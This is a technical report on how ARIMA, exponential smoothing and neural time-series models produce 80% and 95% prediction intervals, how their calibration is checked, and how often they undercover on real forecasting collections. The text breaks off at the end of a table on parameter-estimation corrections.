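# Prediction intervals from simulated forecast paths for neural and hybrid time-series models, and their calibration

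## What do 80% and 95% prediction intervals promise, and how is the promise checked?

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, such as a bakery's daily sales or the hourly wind speed at a power station. A forecast of the value at time n + h, made from the observations up to time n, has horizon h. The forecast can be a single number, called a point forecast, or a range with a probability attached, called a prediction interval. For example, a 95% prediction interval might state that tomorrow's sales will lie between 80 and 120 loaves with probability 95%. The levels 80% and 95% are mostly a convention. RDocumentation lists them as the defaults of the R function that forecasts with neural networks.

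The range helps a sales manager decide how much stock to make, an example from *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998). A point forecast doesn't show how likely the manager is to be left with unsold goods or unserved customers.

### Models and their errors

One of the simplest time-series models is the first-order autoregression, X_t = αX_{t−1} + ε_t. Each value is a fixed fraction α of the previous one plus a random shock ε_t, called the innovation. Innovations can't be observed, so forecasters estimate them from the residuals, the gaps between the observations and the fitted model's one-step predictions. Chatfield distinguishes both from the out-of-sample forecast error, the gap between a forecast and an outcome that came after the data used for fitting. If the model were right and never changed, the three would behave much alike. In practice, out-of-sample errors usually vary more than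 the residuals, often much more, and they grow with the horizon because the shocks accumulate. An interval whose width comes from the residuals may therefore be too narrow.

Four kinds of forecast recur throughout this report. ARIMA models predict a series as a linear function of its own past values and past shocks, often after differencing, which means replacing each value with its change from the one before. The autoregression above is an ARIMA model. ETS (exponential smoothing) models keep running estimates of a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and update them after each observation. In the simplest version, the new forecast is a weighted average of the latest observation and the previous forecast.

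A neural autoregression also predicts the next value from recent ones, but it replaces the linear formula with a neural network, a flexible function f whose weights the software fits to the data: y_t = f(y_{t−1}, …, y_{t−p}) + ε_t. The label NNAR(p,k) means p past values, or lags, and k hidden nodes. The model has no ready formula for its intervals, so the software draws a shock, adds it to the prediction, feeds the result back in as an input and repeats. This produces one simulated future, or sample path. As R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* explains, a few hundred or thousand such paths give a good picture of the forecast distribution implied by the fitted network.

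A hybrid forecast combines several models, either by averaging their forecasts or by fitting one model to the residuals of another. Mills (2020), in *Neural Network–Based Forecasting Strategies in SAS® Viya®*, gives the usual reason for combining them, which is that classical linear models are economical and often do well but miss nonlinear relationships that neural networks capture.

### What the interval is about

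A prediction interval gives a range for a future value that somebody will observe, whereas a confidence interval gives a range for a fixed quantity that nobody observes, such as a long-run average or a model's coefficient. Suppose the bakery sold 100 loaves a day on average over 400 days, with a standard deviation of 10 and no trend. The 95% confidence interval for its long-run average runs from about 99 to 101, and the 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's sales runs from about 80 to 120. Another thousand days of records would narrow the confidence interval but leave the prediction interval about 40 loaves wide, because daily sales vary however well the baker knows their average. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a time-series forecast. A prediction interval should ideally account for all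 five, while a confidence interval usually measures only the uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

The nominal level of an interval is its stated probability, written 1 − α, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval and 0.2 for an 80% interval. This α is unrelated to the coefficient in the autoregression. Empirical coverage is the share of observed outcomes that fell inside their intervals, and undercoverage means that this share is below the nominal level. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so a calibrated set of 80% intervals contains about 80% of the outcomes.

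Most published intervals are also central. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, include this condition in their definition: the outcome should fall below a 1 − α interval with probability α/2 and above it with probability α/2. If 5% of outcomes fall above a 95% interval and none fall below, its coverage is correct but it sits too low. Counting the misses on each side separately reveals this error, which a count of hits alone does not detect.

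### Width and the interval score

Prediction intervals must be judged by width as well as coverage. An interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the outcome, as *QuantSightBench* (2026) notes, but it is useless. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) state the aim as making forecasts as concentrated as possible subject to calibration.

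The interval score puts the two together in one number. For an interval from l to u at nominal level 1 − α and an outcome y, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

The first term is the interval's width. The other two penalize a miss in proportion to its distance from the interval, and at most one of them is above zero. Lower scores are better. The multiplier 2/α is 10 for an 80% interval and 40 for a 95% interval, so the penalty for a miss of the same distance is four times as large at 95%.

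On a day when the bakery sells 107 loaves, one forecaster had given the narrow interval 95 to 105, which misses by 2, and another had given the wide interval 80 to 120. At the 95% level, the narrow interval scores 10 + 40 × 2 = 90 and the wide one scores 40. At the 80% level, the wide interval still scores 40, but the narrow one scores 10 + 10 × 2 = 30, which is better because lower scores are better, even though the interval missed.

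That conclusion is based on one lucky day. We can calculate the long-run averages if daily sales follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The table also includes a third interval for comparison.

| Interval | Share of days covered | Score at 107, 95% level | Score at 107, 80% level | Average score, 95% level | Average score, 80% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 to 105 | 38% | 90 | 30 | 168 | 50 |
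| 87 to 113 | 81% | 26 | 26 | 62 | 35 |
| 80 to 120 | 95% | 40 | 40 | 47 | 42 |

Averaged over many days, the narrow interval scores worst at both levels. The interval that covers about 80% of days scores best when the stated level is 80%, and the one that covers 95% scores best when the stated level is 95%.

This result comes from the multiplier, 2/α. Raising the upper limit by a small amount always adds that amount to the width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount on each day when the outcome lies above the limit. The two effects balance on average when the outcome has probability α/2 of exceeding the limit, as it should for the upper limit of a central interval. The same holds at the lower end. Allen and colleagues call a score with this property consistent, meaning that a forecaster who wants the best expected score has no reason to state anything other than the right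 limits.

A simulation in R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* shows that coverage alone can rank models badly. Four models forecast the last 24 months of 1,000 artificial 120-month series, each with a changing level and a seasonal pattern, using 95% intervals. The ETS model of the correct form covered 93.8% of the outcomes. A model with no seasonal component came closer to the target, at 95.8%, but its intervals were on average 2.25 times as wide because it treated seasonal variation as noise, and its interval score was 2.09 times as high. A model with an unnecessary trend covered only 91.0%. The correct model with its true parameters, which are unknown in practice, covered 95.1%.

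### Coverage on average and in a given situation

Prediction intervals can have the right average coverage even when the forecaster ignores useful information. In an experiment by Gneiting and colleagues, each day's outcome is a random number μ, representing that day's weather, plus a standard normal shock. One forecaster sees μ and centres a 90% interval on it. Another ignores μ and issues the same interval every day, based on the long-run spread of outcomes. Over 10,000 days, the informed forecaster's intervals covered 90.0% of outcomes with an average width of 3.29, while the uninformed forecaster's covered 90.7% with an average width of 4.65.

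The uninformed forecaster's interval runs from about −2.33 to 2.33. It contains the outcome with probability 98% when μ is 0 and about 63% when μ is 2. Average coverage doesn't show that the interval falls far short of 90% on days when μ is 2.

In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) complained that most researchers in his field assumed the size of the errors stayed constant, even when it clearly did not, and tested only average coverage. He applied his work to exchange rates, which have calm and turbulent spells, so a constant-width interval is too wide in the calm spells and too narrow in the turbulent ones. This problem can be detected by recording each hit as 1 and each miss as 0. For one-step forecasts, the sequence must have the right mean and its entries must be independent of one another, according to the blog post *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation* (2018).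 Clustered misses violate the independence condition.

Evaluators now use several checks of this kind:

- *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the worst gap between actual and nominal miss rates in any window of 100 or 250 forecasts, because a bad spell after a sudden change can vanish in a long average.
- *Spectral Similarity Weights for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) splits the seasonal cycle into up to four parts and measures coverage in each.
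- Allen and colleagues go further and ask whether the limits are right given the interval itself. Since the same interval seldom recurs, they estimate this indirectly, by splitting the average interval score into a part for the difficulty of the series, a credit for the information in the forecasts and a charge for miscalibration.

Each occasion has only one outcome, so these checks can't show that an interval has the stated chance of containing the outcome every time. They can only detect failures in the groups of forecasts that someone chose to examine.

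### One horizon or the whole path

Software usually computes a separate interval for each horizon. The forecasting company Nixtla says in its documentation that its intervals treat each step on its own, with no information about how the steps relate. Twelve monthly 95% intervals therefore don't imply a 95% chance that the whole year stays inside the band. Chatfield warns that the chance of at least one miss is much greater than 5%. If the monthly errors were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. Real forecast errors from one origin tend to be positively correlated, which lowers the chance by an amount that depends on the strength of the correlation.

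A band for the whole path has to be wider to make up for this. Even a small gain in path coverage can come with a considerably wider band. *Think Before You Forecast* (2026) compares a method that covered 88.5% of complete paths at a mean width of 4.916 with one that covered 90.1% at 5.875, a gain of 1.6 percentage points in coverage for about 20% more width. Unless the text specifies a path, coverage here means coverage at one horizon or averaged over horizons.

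### Testing by rolling origin

All of these measures must be computed on outcomes the model has not seen. In the simplest test, the forecaster holds back the end of the series, fits the model to the rest and forecasts once. Svetunkov (2025), in *Rolling Origin*, notes that in such a fixed-origin test an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more appropriate one.

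Rolling-origin testing repeats the check from successive origins, where the origin is the last time point the model may use. The forecaster fits the model to the early part of the series, forecasts horizons 1 to H, and stores the intervals. The origin then moves forward one step, and the forecaster refits and forecasts again until the data run out. The fitting window may grow at each step or keep a fixed length. The results form an array with a row for each origin and a column for each horizon, and each column's coverage, width and interval score show how the intervals behave at that horizon. Hyndman's R function *tsCV* stores its forecast errors in this form.

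With 120 months of data and a first fit on 60, the procedure gives 60 one-step forecasts but only 49 twelve-step ones, because the last eleven origins have no outcome twelve months on. Longer horizons always have fewer forecasts for checking coverage. *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) applies the scheme to electricity prices in five Australian regions, at horizons of 15 to 60 minutes, and reports coverage both overall and over rolling windows. Overall coverage was generally close to nominal, but coverage within the windows varied with the method and the horizon.

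### How much a coverage figure can show

Observed coverage is an estimate, often a rough one. If N forecasts are independent and the true coverage is p, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100 forecasts at 95%, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), about 2.2 percentage points, and at 80% it is 4 points. An observed coverage of 91% from 100 intervals is less than two standard errors below 95%, so it is weak evidence of a fault. Reducing the standard error at 95% to half a percentage point takes 1,900 independent forecasts.

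Before running its 1,000 series, R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* tested the four models on a single series, forecasting 24 months. The intervals from three models covered all 24 outcomes. Intervals with a true coverage of 95% would do that 29% of the time even if the outcomes were independent, so this result means little. The model with the unnecessary trend covered 13 of 24 outcomes, or 54%, compared with 91% across the 1,000 series. All 24 forecasts came from a single origin, so one wrong trend can make many of them miss together.

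Rolling origins reduce this problem but don't remove it. Two twelve-month forecasts made a month apart share eleven months of shocks, so if one misses, the other probably misses too. Gneiting and colleagues note that even ideal forecasts h steps ahead can be dependent across origins up to h − 1 steps apart. Short runs of misses at long horizons therefore don't prove that a model is bad, and the test of independent hits applies unmodified only to one-step forecasts. Among 100 monthly forecasts made twelve months ahead, at most nine have forecast periods that do not overlap. The 100 forecasts therefore provide as much evidence as somewhere between nine and 100 independent ones. With nine, the standard error at the 95% level would be about 7 points.

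To get more observations, forecasters usually pool many series, first dividing interval widths and scores by a measure of each series' scale so that the averages are meaningful. Pooling helps most when the series are largely independent. If a recession hits thousands of sales series in the same month, testing on all of them in that month is closer to having one observation than thousands.

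## How do ARIMA and ETS models produce their intervals?

For most ARIMA and ETS models, software computes the prediction interval from one short formula:

point forecast ± k × σ_h.

Here σ_h is the standard deviation of the forecast error at horizon h. The multiplier k is 1.28 for an 80% interval and 1.96 for a 95% interval, because 80% and 95% of a normal distribution lie within that many standard deviations of the mean. The 95% interval is therefore always about 1.53 times as wide as the 80% one. Chatfield points out that the formula assumes that the point forecast is right on average and that the errors are normally distributed.

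One step ahead, σ_h is σ, the standard deviation of the innovations. At longer horizons σ_h usually grows, at a rate that depends heavily on the model.

### ARIMA: adding up the shocks

An ARIMA model has a second form, in which each value is a weighted sum of all the shocks so far, plus a starting value if the model uses differencing:

y_t = ε_t + ψ₁ε_{t−1} + ψ₂ε_{t−2} + …

The weight ψ_j (psi) is the share of a shock that remains in the series j steps later. *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models* (Snyder, Ord and Koehler, 1997) describes the general method for finding the weights, which is to divide the model's moving-average polynomial by its autoregressive polynomial. For simple models, the weights are clear without algebra.

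Suppose a forecaster at time n wants the value at time n + h. The shocks up to time n have already happened, and their weighted sum is the point forecast. The next h shocks are unknown and average zero, so the forecast leaves them out, and together they make up the whole error: ε_{n+h} + ψ₁ε_{n+h−1} + … + ψ_{h−1}ε_{n+1}. The shocks are independent and have the same variance σ², so their variances add:

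σ_h² = σ²(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_{h−1}).

In a random walk, y_t = y_{t−1} + ε_t, each shock has a permanent effect, so it has weight 1 in the forecast error. The h-step forecast variance is therefore hσ², and the interval widens with the square root of the horizon. With σ = 10, the 95% interval is ±19.6 one step ahead and ±87.7 twenty steps ahead.

In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), y_t = φy_{t−1} + ε_t with φ between −1 and 1, each step keeps only the fraction φ of what was there before, so ψ_j = φ^j. The squared weights form a geometric series, which gives

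σ_h² = σ²(1 − φ^{2h})/(1 − φ²).

As h grows, the forecast variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²). With σ = 10 and φ = 0.8, the standard deviation σ_h never exceeds 16.7. At long horizons, the point forecast has returned to the long-run mean, and the interval reflects the ordinary spread of the series around that mean.

Some writers have recommended hσ² as an approximate variance of the h-step forecast error for any model. Chatfield advises against it because it holds only for a random walk. For the AR(1) above, the formula would make the interval 20 steps ahead 2.7 times too wide.

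### ETS: a shock that partly stays

Simple exponential smoothing, the ETS model with neither trend nor seasonality, has two equations:

y_t = ℓ_{t−1} + ε_t and ℓ_t = ℓ_{t−1} + αε_t.

The smoothing parameter α, which is unrelated to the α in the nominal level 1 − α, is the fraction of each shock that the level ℓ absorbs. That fraction then stays in the level for good. So a future value is today's level, plus α times each shock between now and then, plus the full final shock, and the variance is

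σ_h² = σ²[1 + α²(h − 1)].

With σ = 10, α = 0.5 and h = 5, the variance is 100 × (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 200 and the standard deviation is 14.1. The 95% interval is the point forecast ± 27.7, and the 80% interval is ± 18.1. If the current level is 100, the 95% interval runs from 72.3 to 127.7.

The same variance follows from the ARIMA formula. Chatfield notes that simple exponential smoothing is the best forecasting method for the ARIMA(0,1,1) model, whose psi weights all equal α after the first. Hyndman and Khandakar write in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (2008) that all linear exponential smoothing models are special cases of ARIMA models, but many other ARIMA models have no ETS counterpart.

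If the model has a trend, a shock also changes the slope by a fraction β of the shock, and this change accumulates, so the weight on a shock j steps old becomes α + βj. The variance then grows with the cube of the horizon (*Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of the 2008 textbook on exponential smoothing by Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder). The table gives σ_h for four models with the same one-step error, σ = 10.

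| Model | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1), φ = 0.8 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| Simple exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 24.0 |
| Random walk | 10.0 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 31.6 | 44.7 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 18.2 | 32.6 | 70.3 |

At 20 steps the widest interval is more than four times as wide as the narrowest, though one-step errors alone would not distinguish the models. The choice of model therefore matters more for long-range intervals than the details of the formula. For ARIMA models, much of that choice is whether to difference the data. At 20 steps, an AR(1) with φ = 0.95 has σ_h = 29.9 and a random walk has 44.7, about 50% more, yet 50 observations are often too few to tell whether φ is 0.95 or 1. Hyndman and Khandakar's automatic procedure uses a statistical test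 to decide whether to difference. They prefer as few differences as possible, partly because unnecessary ones widen the intervals.

### Models with multiplicative parts

The label ETS(·,·,·) gives the form of a model's error, trend and seasonality, in that order. A stands for additive, M for multiplicative and N for none. An additive seasonal effect might add 20 units every December, and a multiplicative one might add 20%. A trend can also be damped, so that it gradually flattens out. Combining two kinds of error, five of trend and three of seasonality gives 30 models.

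ETS errors can be additive, measured in the units of the series, or multiplicative, measured as a percentage of the current forecast. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, in the online textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, notes that the two versions of a model give the same point forecasts if their smoothing parameters are the same, but different prediction intervals. For simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.5, a level of 100 and multiplicative errors with a standard deviation of 10%, the forecast standard deviation five steps ahead is 14.2, almost the same as the 14.1 of the additive model above. At a level of 200 it doubles to 28.4, while the additive model still gives 14.1. A series whose fluctuations grow with its level needs the multiplicative version, and accuracy measures for point forecasts can't show this.

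Koehler, Hyndman and colleagues (2005), in *Prediction intervals for exponential smoothing using two new classes of state space models*, derived exact variance formulas for three classes of these models. The classes contain 15 of the 30:

- the six models with additive errors and no multiplicative part;
- the same six with multiplicative errors;
- three with multiplicative errors and multiplicative seasonality, whose trend is absent, additive or damped additive.

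Software has to simulate future paths for the other 15 ETS models. Twelve of them have a multiplicative trend, and the other three combine additive errors with multiplicative seasonality. The interval's limits are percentiles of the simulated values. In an example in *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, the 90% interval for a French company's exports 16 quarters ahead runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 5,000 simulated values.

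According to the chapter, eleven of the simulated models have infinite theoretical forecast variance at very long horizons, because their equations can involve division by a number close to zero. This seldom matters at short or medium horizons, and most users never use these models. Hyndman and Khandakar's *ets* function, which picks an ETS model automatically, leaves out multiplicative trends by default.

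Multiplicative seasonality also means that an interval can get narrower as the horizon grows. In the chapter's quarterly example, the forecast seven quarters ahead is a seasonal peak of 136.8, with a standard deviation of 9.7, while the forecast for the following quarter is 92.8, with a standard deviation of 7.1. Such models also have a simpler approximate formula, which is exact within the first seasonal cycle. In the same example, it understated the standard deviation by 2% to 4% over the next two years, a small error compared with the others discussed below.

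### Resampled residuals in place of normal shocks

The multipliers 1.28 and 1.96 are right only if the shocks are normal. Chatfield mentions a study of monthly counts of business telephone lines in which the forecast errors were closer to a skewed gamma distribution than to a normal one. He also notes that annual economic series with steady growth often have errors skewed to the right.

The normal formula can give nearly the right coverage even when the shocks are not normal. Suppose the shocks follow an exponential distribution, shifted to have mean zero and scaled to have σ = 10. No shock is below −10, but large positive ones are fairly common. The formula's one-step 95% interval is ±19.6 around the forecast, which covers 94.8% of outcomes, but every miss is above the interval. A central 95% interval would run from 9.7 below the forecast to 26.9 above it.

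One remedy is to draw each future shock at random, with replacement, from the model's past residuals, so that the simulated shocks keep any skewness or heavy tails in the residuals. In version 9.0.1 of the R package *forecast* (Hyndman, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting Functions for Time Series and Linear Models*), the functions for ARIMA and ETS forecasts use the formula by default where one exists. Setting *simulate* to true produces simulated paths with normal shocks, and setting *bootstrap* to true produces paths with resampled residuals. Both use 5,000 paths by default. Users can also supply a table of future shocks from another source.

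Resampling drops the assumption of normal shocks but keeps the rest of the model, including the requirement that residuals be independent and equally variable over time. It also estimates the tails of the shock distribution poorly when the series is short. With 50 residuals, the upper limit of a one-step 95% interval depends on the largest one or two, so a single unusual month can set it.

### Undoing a transformation

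When a series fluctuates more at higher levels, forecasters often fit the model to transformed data. The Box-Cox transformation has one parameter, λ. It takes the logarithm of y when λ = 0 and otherwise replaces y with (y^λ − 1)/λ, so λ = 0.5 works like a square root. The software forecasts on the transformed scale, then reverses the transformation for the point forecast and both interval limits.

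Reversing the log transformation doesn't change the interval's coverage. The logarithm of sales is below a limit exactly when sales are below the antilogarithm of that limit, so if an interval contains the log value 95% of the time, the back-transformed interval contains the original value 95% of the time. If a nominal 95% interval on the log scale covers only 85% of outcomes, the back-transformed interval also covers only 85%.

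A log transformation makes the interval asymmetric on the original scale. Suppose the forecast of log sales is log 100, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval on the log scale is log 100 ± 0.392, which becomes 67.6 to 148.0 on the original scale, 32 below the forecast and 48 above it. A model on the original scale with a standard deviation of 20 would give the same point forecast and an interval from 60.8 to 139.2. If the standard deviations were 0.5 and 50, the log model's interval would be 37.5 to 266 and the other model's would be 2 to 198. According to the textbook section *Transformations and adjustments*, a transformation sometimes changes the forecasts little but the intervals a lot.

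R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) explains that the back-transformed point forecast is the median of the forecast distribution if the distribution is symmetric on the transformed scale. This is a problem when adding up forecasts, for example from branches to a whole company, because medians don't add up the way means do. The documentation of fable, a newer R forecasting package, gives the usual correction, which adds half the forecast variance times the second derivative of the back-transformation. In the first example above, this raises the point forecast from 100 to 102. The interval limits need no correction because they are percentiles.

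### What the formulas leave out

All the formulas so far assume that the forecaster knows the model and its parameters. In practice, the forecaster estimates φ, α and σ from the data and uses the estimates in place of the true values. Snyder and colleagues call this the plug-in method and expected its intervals to be too narrow. Free Range Stats contrasts this with ordinary regression, where the standard interval usually allows for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

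Part of the reason is that most time-series models have no exact formula for how errors in the estimated parameters affect the forecast. For example, an AR(1) forecast five steps ahead multiplies the latest value by φ⁵, so an error in φ affects it nonlinearly. Snyder and colleagues proposed two approximations. One treats the forecast as roughly linear in the parameters, and the other simulates futures using parameter values drawn at random in proportion to their plausibility.

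The effect of parameter estimation error depends on the model. Chatfield describes it as proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, and as potentially important below about 50 observations, particularly for models with many parameters at long horizons. For an AR(1) around a known mean, a standard approximation to the extra variance is h²φ^{2(h−1)}σ²/n. With φ = 0.8, 50 observations and a horizon of five steps, it widens the interval by less than 2%, because φ^{2(h−1)} shrinks as the horizon grows, so the error in φ has little effect on the forecast.

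A wrong model can cause much larger errors than imprecise parameter estimates. Chatfield describes a study by Draper (1995) in which ten economic models forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that uncertainty about the future, given the chosen model, accounted for only about 20% of the total variance. An interval that reflects only that share is less than half as wide as it should be.

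### A case with an exact correction: the random walk with drift

A forecaster can calculate the effect of parameter uncertainty exactly for a random walk with drift, which changes by a constant c plus a shock at each step: y_t = y_{t−1} + c + ε_t. The natural estimate of c is the average of the T − 1 observed changes, and its variance is σ²/(T − 1). The forecast h steps ahead is the last value plus h times the estimate.

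The error of this forecast has two independent parts. The h future shocks contribute a variance of hσ². The error in the estimated drift is multiplied by h, since the forecast repeats it at every step, and contributes h²σ²/(T − 1). Together they give

σ_h² = hσ²[1 + h/(T − 1)].

The formula for known parameters gives a forecast variance of only hσ². With 50 observations and a horizon of 40, the correction factor is 1 + 40/49 = 1.82. Its square root is 1.35, so the interval should be about 35% wider. It should be 12% wider at 12 steps and 1% wider at one step. Unlike the error in φ, the error in the drift accumulates, and it matters most when a trend is projected far ahead from a short history.

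R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* compares two functions in the *forecast* package by fitting the same model to 50 simulated observations with a drift of −2.5 and a shock standard deviation of 4. *Arima* ignores the uncertainty in the drift, while *rwf* includes it. Calculated with the true standard deviation, the 95% interval 40 steps ahead is ±49.6 without drift uncertainty and ±66.8 with it. The narrower interval would contain the outcome only about 85% of the time, and the corresponding 80% interval about 66%, even though the model is correct and its shocks are normal. According to the 2026 manual, the two functions still differ in this way, so *Arima* gives the narrower interval for this model.

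## How often do ARIMA and ETS intervals contain the outcome?

ARIMA and ETS intervals usually contain the outcome less often than their nominal level. In the random walk with drift, estimating one parameter lowered the coverage of a 95% interval to about 85% at a horizon of 40, even though the model was right and the shocks were normal, neither of which is guaranteed for real series.

*A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2002) presented an automatic procedure based on ETS models and tested its prediction intervals on held-out data. Hyndman later reported the result on R-bloggers, writing that nominal 95% ETS intervals may cover only 71% to 87% of outcomes. If forecast errors were normal and centred on zero, an interval with 71% coverage would have 54% of the width needed for 95% coverage, and one with 87%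 coverage would have 77%.

### Three collections of real series

Ellis (2016), in *Prediction intervals for ensemble time series forecasts*, calls large collections of real series the only credible test of a forecasting method. Much of the evidence on ARIMA and ETS comes from three such collections. Two are from forecasting competitions: M1 (1982), with 1,001 series, and M3 (2000), with 3,003. Both mix yearly, quarterly and monthly data on companies, industries, economies and populations. The third has 1,311 tourism series.

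Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987) studied intervals for the M1 series in *Confidence Intervals*. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals in the data used for fitting, but far more did in the forecast period, for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. Lusk and Belhadjali had reported a year earlier that 95% intervals from ARMA models (ARIMA models without differencing) contained only about 80% of later observations in 111 of these series. Since coverage was about right in the fitting data, non-normal shocks can't be the main problem, and most of the loss of coverage happens between fitting and forecasting.

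Peter Ellis, who writes the blog Free Range Stats, ran the automatic ETS and ARIMA functions in R on every M3 series. He counted how many held-back outcomes fell inside the default intervals, then repeated the count with intervals from simulated paths and resampled residuals.

| Model and type of interval | Coverage of 80% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ETS, formula | 75% | 90% |
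| ETS, simulated with resampled residuals | 72% | 88% |
| ARIMA, formula | 74% | 88% |
| ARIMA, simulated with resampled residuals | 70% | 86% |

The 95% interval from the ETS formula missed 10% of outcomes, twice the nominal 5%, and the simulated ARIMA interval missed 14%. Sampling error doesn't explain these excess misses, because the standard error would be below one percentage point even if each series counted as a single independent forecast.

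With normal errors, the ETS formula intervals would need to be 11% wider to reach 80% coverage but 19% wider to reach 95%, so no single widening factor would correct both. A likely reason is that the misses are spread unevenly across series. Ellis found a small group of series in which every outcome fell outside the interval, and a modest widening does little for those.

Simulation made the intervals slightly worse. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023), which compares new variants of ETS with the standard R functions on M3, likewise reports that simulated ETS and ARIMA intervals were narrower and performed worse than those from the formula. One possible reason is that the residuals are too small because the parameters were fitted to the same observations. A formula can compensate by dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations minus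 the number of parameters. Drawing from the raw residuals omits this correction, which makes intervals about 11% narrower with 20 observations and four parameters.

Results were better on tourism data. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) tested three automatic methods on 366 monthly and 427 quarterly series, and two of them had coverage satisfactorily close to nominal. *Beyond point forecasting* (Kim, Wong and colleagues, 2011) studied 13 monthly series of tourist arrivals in Hong Kong and Australia. It found the intervals from seasonal ARIMA and ETS models satisfactory, but not those from a plain autoregression.

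Ellis's ETS intervals reached or exceeded nominal coverage on the monthly and quarterly tourism series, on only the monthly series in M3, and on no group in M1. Undercoverage is therefore common but not universal, and a result from one subject area can't safely be assumed to hold in another. Coverage was poor for yearly data in all three collections. Even a deliberately wide interval that Ellis built by combining ETS and ARIMA covered too few outcomes on non-seasonal series in all three.

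### Does coverage improve with the forecast horizon?

In his M3 test, Ellis plotted each series' coverage against the number of periods forecast and found that it rose. He suggested that intervals widen with the horizon until the randomness they include outweighs the error from using a wrong model.

The plot can't support that reading, because the number of periods forecast in M3 depends on the frequency of the data. Yearly series have six, quarterly series and the 174 series labelled "other" have eight, and monthly series have 18. The plot therefore compares yearly series with monthly ones rather than near and distant forecasts of the same series.

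*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* reports the share of outcomes that fell below the 5th percentile of each forecast distribution and the share that fell below the 95th. Subtracting the first share from the second gives the coverage of the 90% interval.

| M3 series | Steps forecast | Observations per series | ETS, coverage of 90% interval | ARIMA, coverage of 90% interval |
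|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 | 20 to 47 | 79% | 73% |
| Quarterly | 8 | 24 to 72 | 82% | 76% |
| Other | 8 | 71 to 104 | 88% | 90% |
| Monthly | 18 | 66 to 144 | 87% | 86% |
| All | 6 to 18 | 20 to 144 | 85% | 83% |

ARIMA's coverage differs by 14 percentage points between the quarterly and "other" series, although both are forecast eight steps ahead. Coverage was slightly better for the "other" series than for the monthly series, which are forecast 18 steps ahead. Coverage follows the length of the history more closely than the length of the forecast. We can't tell from the M3 data whether history length is the cause, because conditions also have more time to change over a yearly step than over a monthly one.

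*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations and 12 steps to forecast. Averaged over the processes, the 80% intervals of the classical methods, including ARIMA and ETS, covered less than 80% of outcomes with 24 observations and at least 80% with 96 or more. Since the simulation varied the length of the history and held everything else fixed, a short history is enough to produce undercoverage.

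The M3 totals are also weighted towards monthly series, which make up 48% of the collection but supply 69% of the forecasts because each has 18 outcomes to check. The ARIMA intervals contained 83% of outcomes overall but 73% for yearly series.

The same counts show that some intervals are misplaced as well as narrow. The target is 5% of outcomes on each side. With ETS, 4.3% of outcomes fell below the interval and 8.6% above it on monthly series, and 7.3% and 13.6% on yearly series. ARIMA intervals erred in the opposite direction on quarterly series, with 14.9% below and 9.4% above.

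### Five sources of error, one of them counted

Free Range Stats separates five reasons why a forecast misses. A baker who fits an ARIMA model to daily sales faces all of them:

- the shocks still to come, such as a rainy Saturday;
- the coefficients, which the software estimates from a limited number of noisy days;
- the orders of the model, meaning the number of lags and the amount of differencing, which the software also picks from the data;
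- the possibility that no ARIMA model describes the sales, for instance if customers react more strongly to price rises than to price cuts;
- a change in conditions, such as a rival opening across the street next month.

The standard interval accounts only for random shocks. According to R-bloggers, simulation could also account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters and the choice of model, but forecasters almost never do this because it takes too long. Experiments with artificial data show how much each omission lowers coverage, because the experimenter knows the true process and can remove the other sources of error.

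### Estimated parameters

Snyder and colleagues isolated the effect of parameter estimation by fitting the additive Holt-Winters model (the ETS model with additive trend and seasonality) to quarterly and monthly series generated from that same model. They used 36 quarterly and 24 monthly combinations of series length, seasonal strength, shock size and smoothing parameters, with ten series for each. They forecast eight quarters or 24 months ahead, with intervals at 90%, 95% and 99%.

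They compared the plug-in interval with their two corrections, the linear approximation and the simulation. The simulation used 1,000 random draws of the smoothing parameters and the shock variance, so it also allowed for error in the estimate of σ. They reported coverage divided by the nominal level, averaged over the three levels and written as a percentage, so 100 means that coverage matched the nominal level on average.

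| Series | Plug-in interval | Linear approximation | Simulated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, 16 observations | 68 | 84 | 89 |
| Quarterly, 36 observations | 83 | 89 | 91 |
| Quarterly, 72 observations | 92 | 95 | 95 |
| Monthly, 36 observations | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Monthly, 72 observations | 90 | 93 | 95 |

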